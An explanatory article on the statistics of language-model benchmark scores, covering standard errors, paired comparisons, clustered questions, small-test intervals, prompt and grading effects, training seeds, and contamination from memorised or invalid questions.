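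According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer HLE-Diamond once but attempt several smaller tests three or five times. One of these is a 40-question subset of the science test CritPt. On Miller's assumption, a score on 40 questions would have a standard error of 7.9 points with one attempt and 5.4 with five, and further attempts could not reduce it below about 4.6.

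Four tests with 40 to 132 tasks each make up half of the index. On the same rough assumption, those four alone would give the index a standard error of about 1.1 points. When Artificial Analysis launched this version, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra 58 to 57.

The spread in scores across reruns of the same test measures only random variation in the model's answers. It leaves out variation from the choice of test items, as does retraining on one fixed split. Wang criticises a 2026 paper on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on variation in the answers alone.

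Even answer noise can be large on a small test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reran nine models 20 times each and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on two mathematics tests of 30 and 40 questions. If answers are independent, the standard deviation on a 30-question test cannot exceed 9.1 points, so the largest reported values may be gaps between the best and worst runs.

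Testers can also lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. If each question has two possible answers and the model always gives the more likely one, it will always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, answer noise vanishes but question noise triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and the total is the same as for a single random answer. Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise was question noise at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, but the total barely changed.

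### Two models on the same questions

Suppose model A scores 68% on HLE-Diamond and model B scores 65%. Someone who knows only the two scores has to treat them as independent, which gives the difference a standard error of 2.1 points. A's lead is then 1.4 standard errors, which is not statistically significant.

If the results for each question are available, a tester can compare models A and B using the paired difference. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, only A is right on 124 and only B is right on 94. A leads by 3 points, and the standard error of the difference is √218/1,000, or about 1.5 points. The lead is therefore about two standard errors, with a p-value of 0.04. This is McNemar's test, which Gorman and Bedrick used to compare part-of-speech taggers.

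Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired difference had about the same variance as one model's score, p(1 − p)/n. A simple statistical model explains this by assuming that both language models have the same chance u of answering a given question correctly and that they answer independently. The variance of the difference on that question is then 2u(1 − u), which averages p(1 − p) across questions if u follows a particular U-shaped distribution, with most values close to 0 or 1. Readers can therefore estimate whether a published lead is significant without seeing the individual answers. The estimate is less accurate on multiple-choice tests when models are mostly guessing.

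Asking each question several times helps more in a paired comparison, because much of the question noise has already cancelled out. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if a tester treats their scores as independent. Wang puts the threshold at 8 points with pairing, and at 2 to 4 with pairing and many answers per problem. With enough answers, even a trivial difference becomes significant. In one of Wang's examples, one model answers each true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and the other 61%, but a majority vote over many answers would bring both to 100%.

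Miller recommended at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on a calculation that 969 would be enough to detect a true gap of three points 80% of the time. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the score difference on one question. Its assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. But the calculation also assumes no answer noise. With one answer per question and Wang's rule, detecting the same gap between models scoring near 68% would take about 1,900 questions. Under the same conditions, the smallest gap detectable 80% of the time on the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond is about 4.1 points.

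Leaderboards usually give each model its own interval, if they give any. On GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on professional tasks, Artificial Analysis lists the top three at 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856 Elo points, each with an interval of 25 to 27 points either side. The intervals are far wider than the gaps between the scores, so the order is uncertain. Separate intervals don't show how much of the noise cancels when two models are compared, so Wang recommends publishing results for every pair.

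### Related questions

Questions about the same passage, or variants of one problem, tend to be right or wrong together, like tagging errors in the same headline. Miller's *clustered standard error* allows for this by adding to the usual variance

(1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test it was only 10% larger. For a comparison of two models, the same formula works with paired differences in place of scores.

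Qiu directly measured the effect of grouping using GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills each with different details. Every test had 100 problems, but the number of templates they came from varied between tests. A small mathematics model answered the problems, and Qiu checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score, points | Coverage, treating problems as independent | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
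|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The usual rule multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.74, the rule gives a factor of 2.8 for ten variants, but the observed factor was 3.5. The difference arises because the rule omits the finite-population correction. A test with 100 templates uses a large part of the pool, so its scores vary less than they would with an unlimited supply of templates. With the correction included, the prediction was almost exact.

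Resampling whole templates works poorly when there are only a few, because a small sample gives little information about how much other templates would differ. Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from earlier results with more templates. In SWE-bench Verified, the groups are software repositories and the correlation is only about 0.04, but taking 40 tasks from two repositories still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

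### Tests with a few dozen questions

The usual 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails on small tests even when the questions are unrelated. If a model gets 40 out of 40 right, the estimated standard error is zero, which implies that the true accuracy is certainly 100%. In simulations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The bootstrap had the same weakness, because it only resamples the observed answers.

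Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula that allows for uncertainty in the standard error, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely. When all 40 of 40 answers are correct, both intervals run from about 91% to 100%. With 680 correct out of 1,000, the Wilson interval differs from the usual one by about a tenth of a percentage point, so the choice of method hardly matters for HLE-Diamond.

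### Prompts and grading

A prompt or grading rule applies to every question at once, so adding questions does not average out its effect. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, tested Llama 3 70B on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU in two formats. It scored 78.7% when the prompt listed the options and the model chose a letter, and 60.6% when they compared the probabilities it assigned to the text of each option. The standard error on about 14,000 questions is only 0.4 points. The format affected rankings less, since scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models.

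Grading rules also change between versions of a leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 with an index of 61 in July. Two weeks later, after an update to some graders and tasks, Artificial Analysis put the model at 63, and the order of the models stayed largely the same. Readers who compare scores from different versions could therefore mistake such a change for progress. Testers can measure the effect of prompts by running several prompts and reporting the spread separately from the standard error.

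### Training seeds and model size

The tests so far compare finished models, but comparing training recipes also requires accounting for random variation in training. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models from scratch, each with seven billion weights and differing only in the seed for the initial weights, and tested them on 13 benchmarks. They found that the spread across seeds was generally well below the 95% interval for the choice of questions. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the spread was 0.21 points, compared with 0.93 points for the interval.

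That comparison sets one standard deviation across seeds against 1.96 standard errors for the choice of questions. Dividing the intervals by 1.96 shows that seeds contributed more variation than the choice of questions on five of the 13 benchmarks, including MMLU (0.57 against 0.37 points) and the mathematics test MATH (0.23 against 0.14).

Few researchers can afford to train ten large models. To find a cheaper measure of noise, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with one billion weights each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. On benchmarks where these runs' scores differed a lot, scores also changed a lot between the last saved versions of a single run. The team therefore used those changes to measure noise, and the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models to measure signal, dividing both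 by the average score.

The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models ranked training datasets in the same order as larger models. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios, instead of all of them, raised that agreement by 2.6 points. But every saved version of a model answers the same questions, so this noise doesn't include variation from the choice of questions. A shorter test with a higher ratio may still estimate performance on new questions less precisely than the full test.

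None of these studies shows that larger language models have more variable scores. Madaan and colleagues and Heineman and colleagues each varied the seed at only one model size. In Wang's comparisons, the total noise on a benchmark depended mainly on accuracy, so a small and a large model that both score 68% should have about the same standard error. They can still differ in how much of that noise is question noise and how much is answer noise. Wang notes that distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another model, tend to answer less consistently than other models with the same accuracy.

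### Faults that every subset shares

Suppose a model would answer 60% of new questions correctly but memorised the answers to 200 of the 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions during training. It gets those 200 right and 480 of the other 800, scoring 68%. The score is eight points too high, but the calculated standard error is still 1.5 points. Testing on random subsets doesn't reveal the problem because about a fifth of the questions in each subset are memorised. Comparing models question by question doesn't help either, since the memorised answers look like a real advantage over a model that never saw them.

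Wrong or unanswerable questions cause a similar problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of widely used tests in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Resampling keeps the proportion of these questions about the same, so people have to check the questions and answers to find them.

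To detect memorisation, a tester can write new questions in the same way as the old ones and check whether the score falls by more than the two standard errors can explain. Keeping questions secret can prevent memorisation, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find invalid questions. Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the October index from Artificial Analysis, although HLE-Diamond is not one of the private tests.
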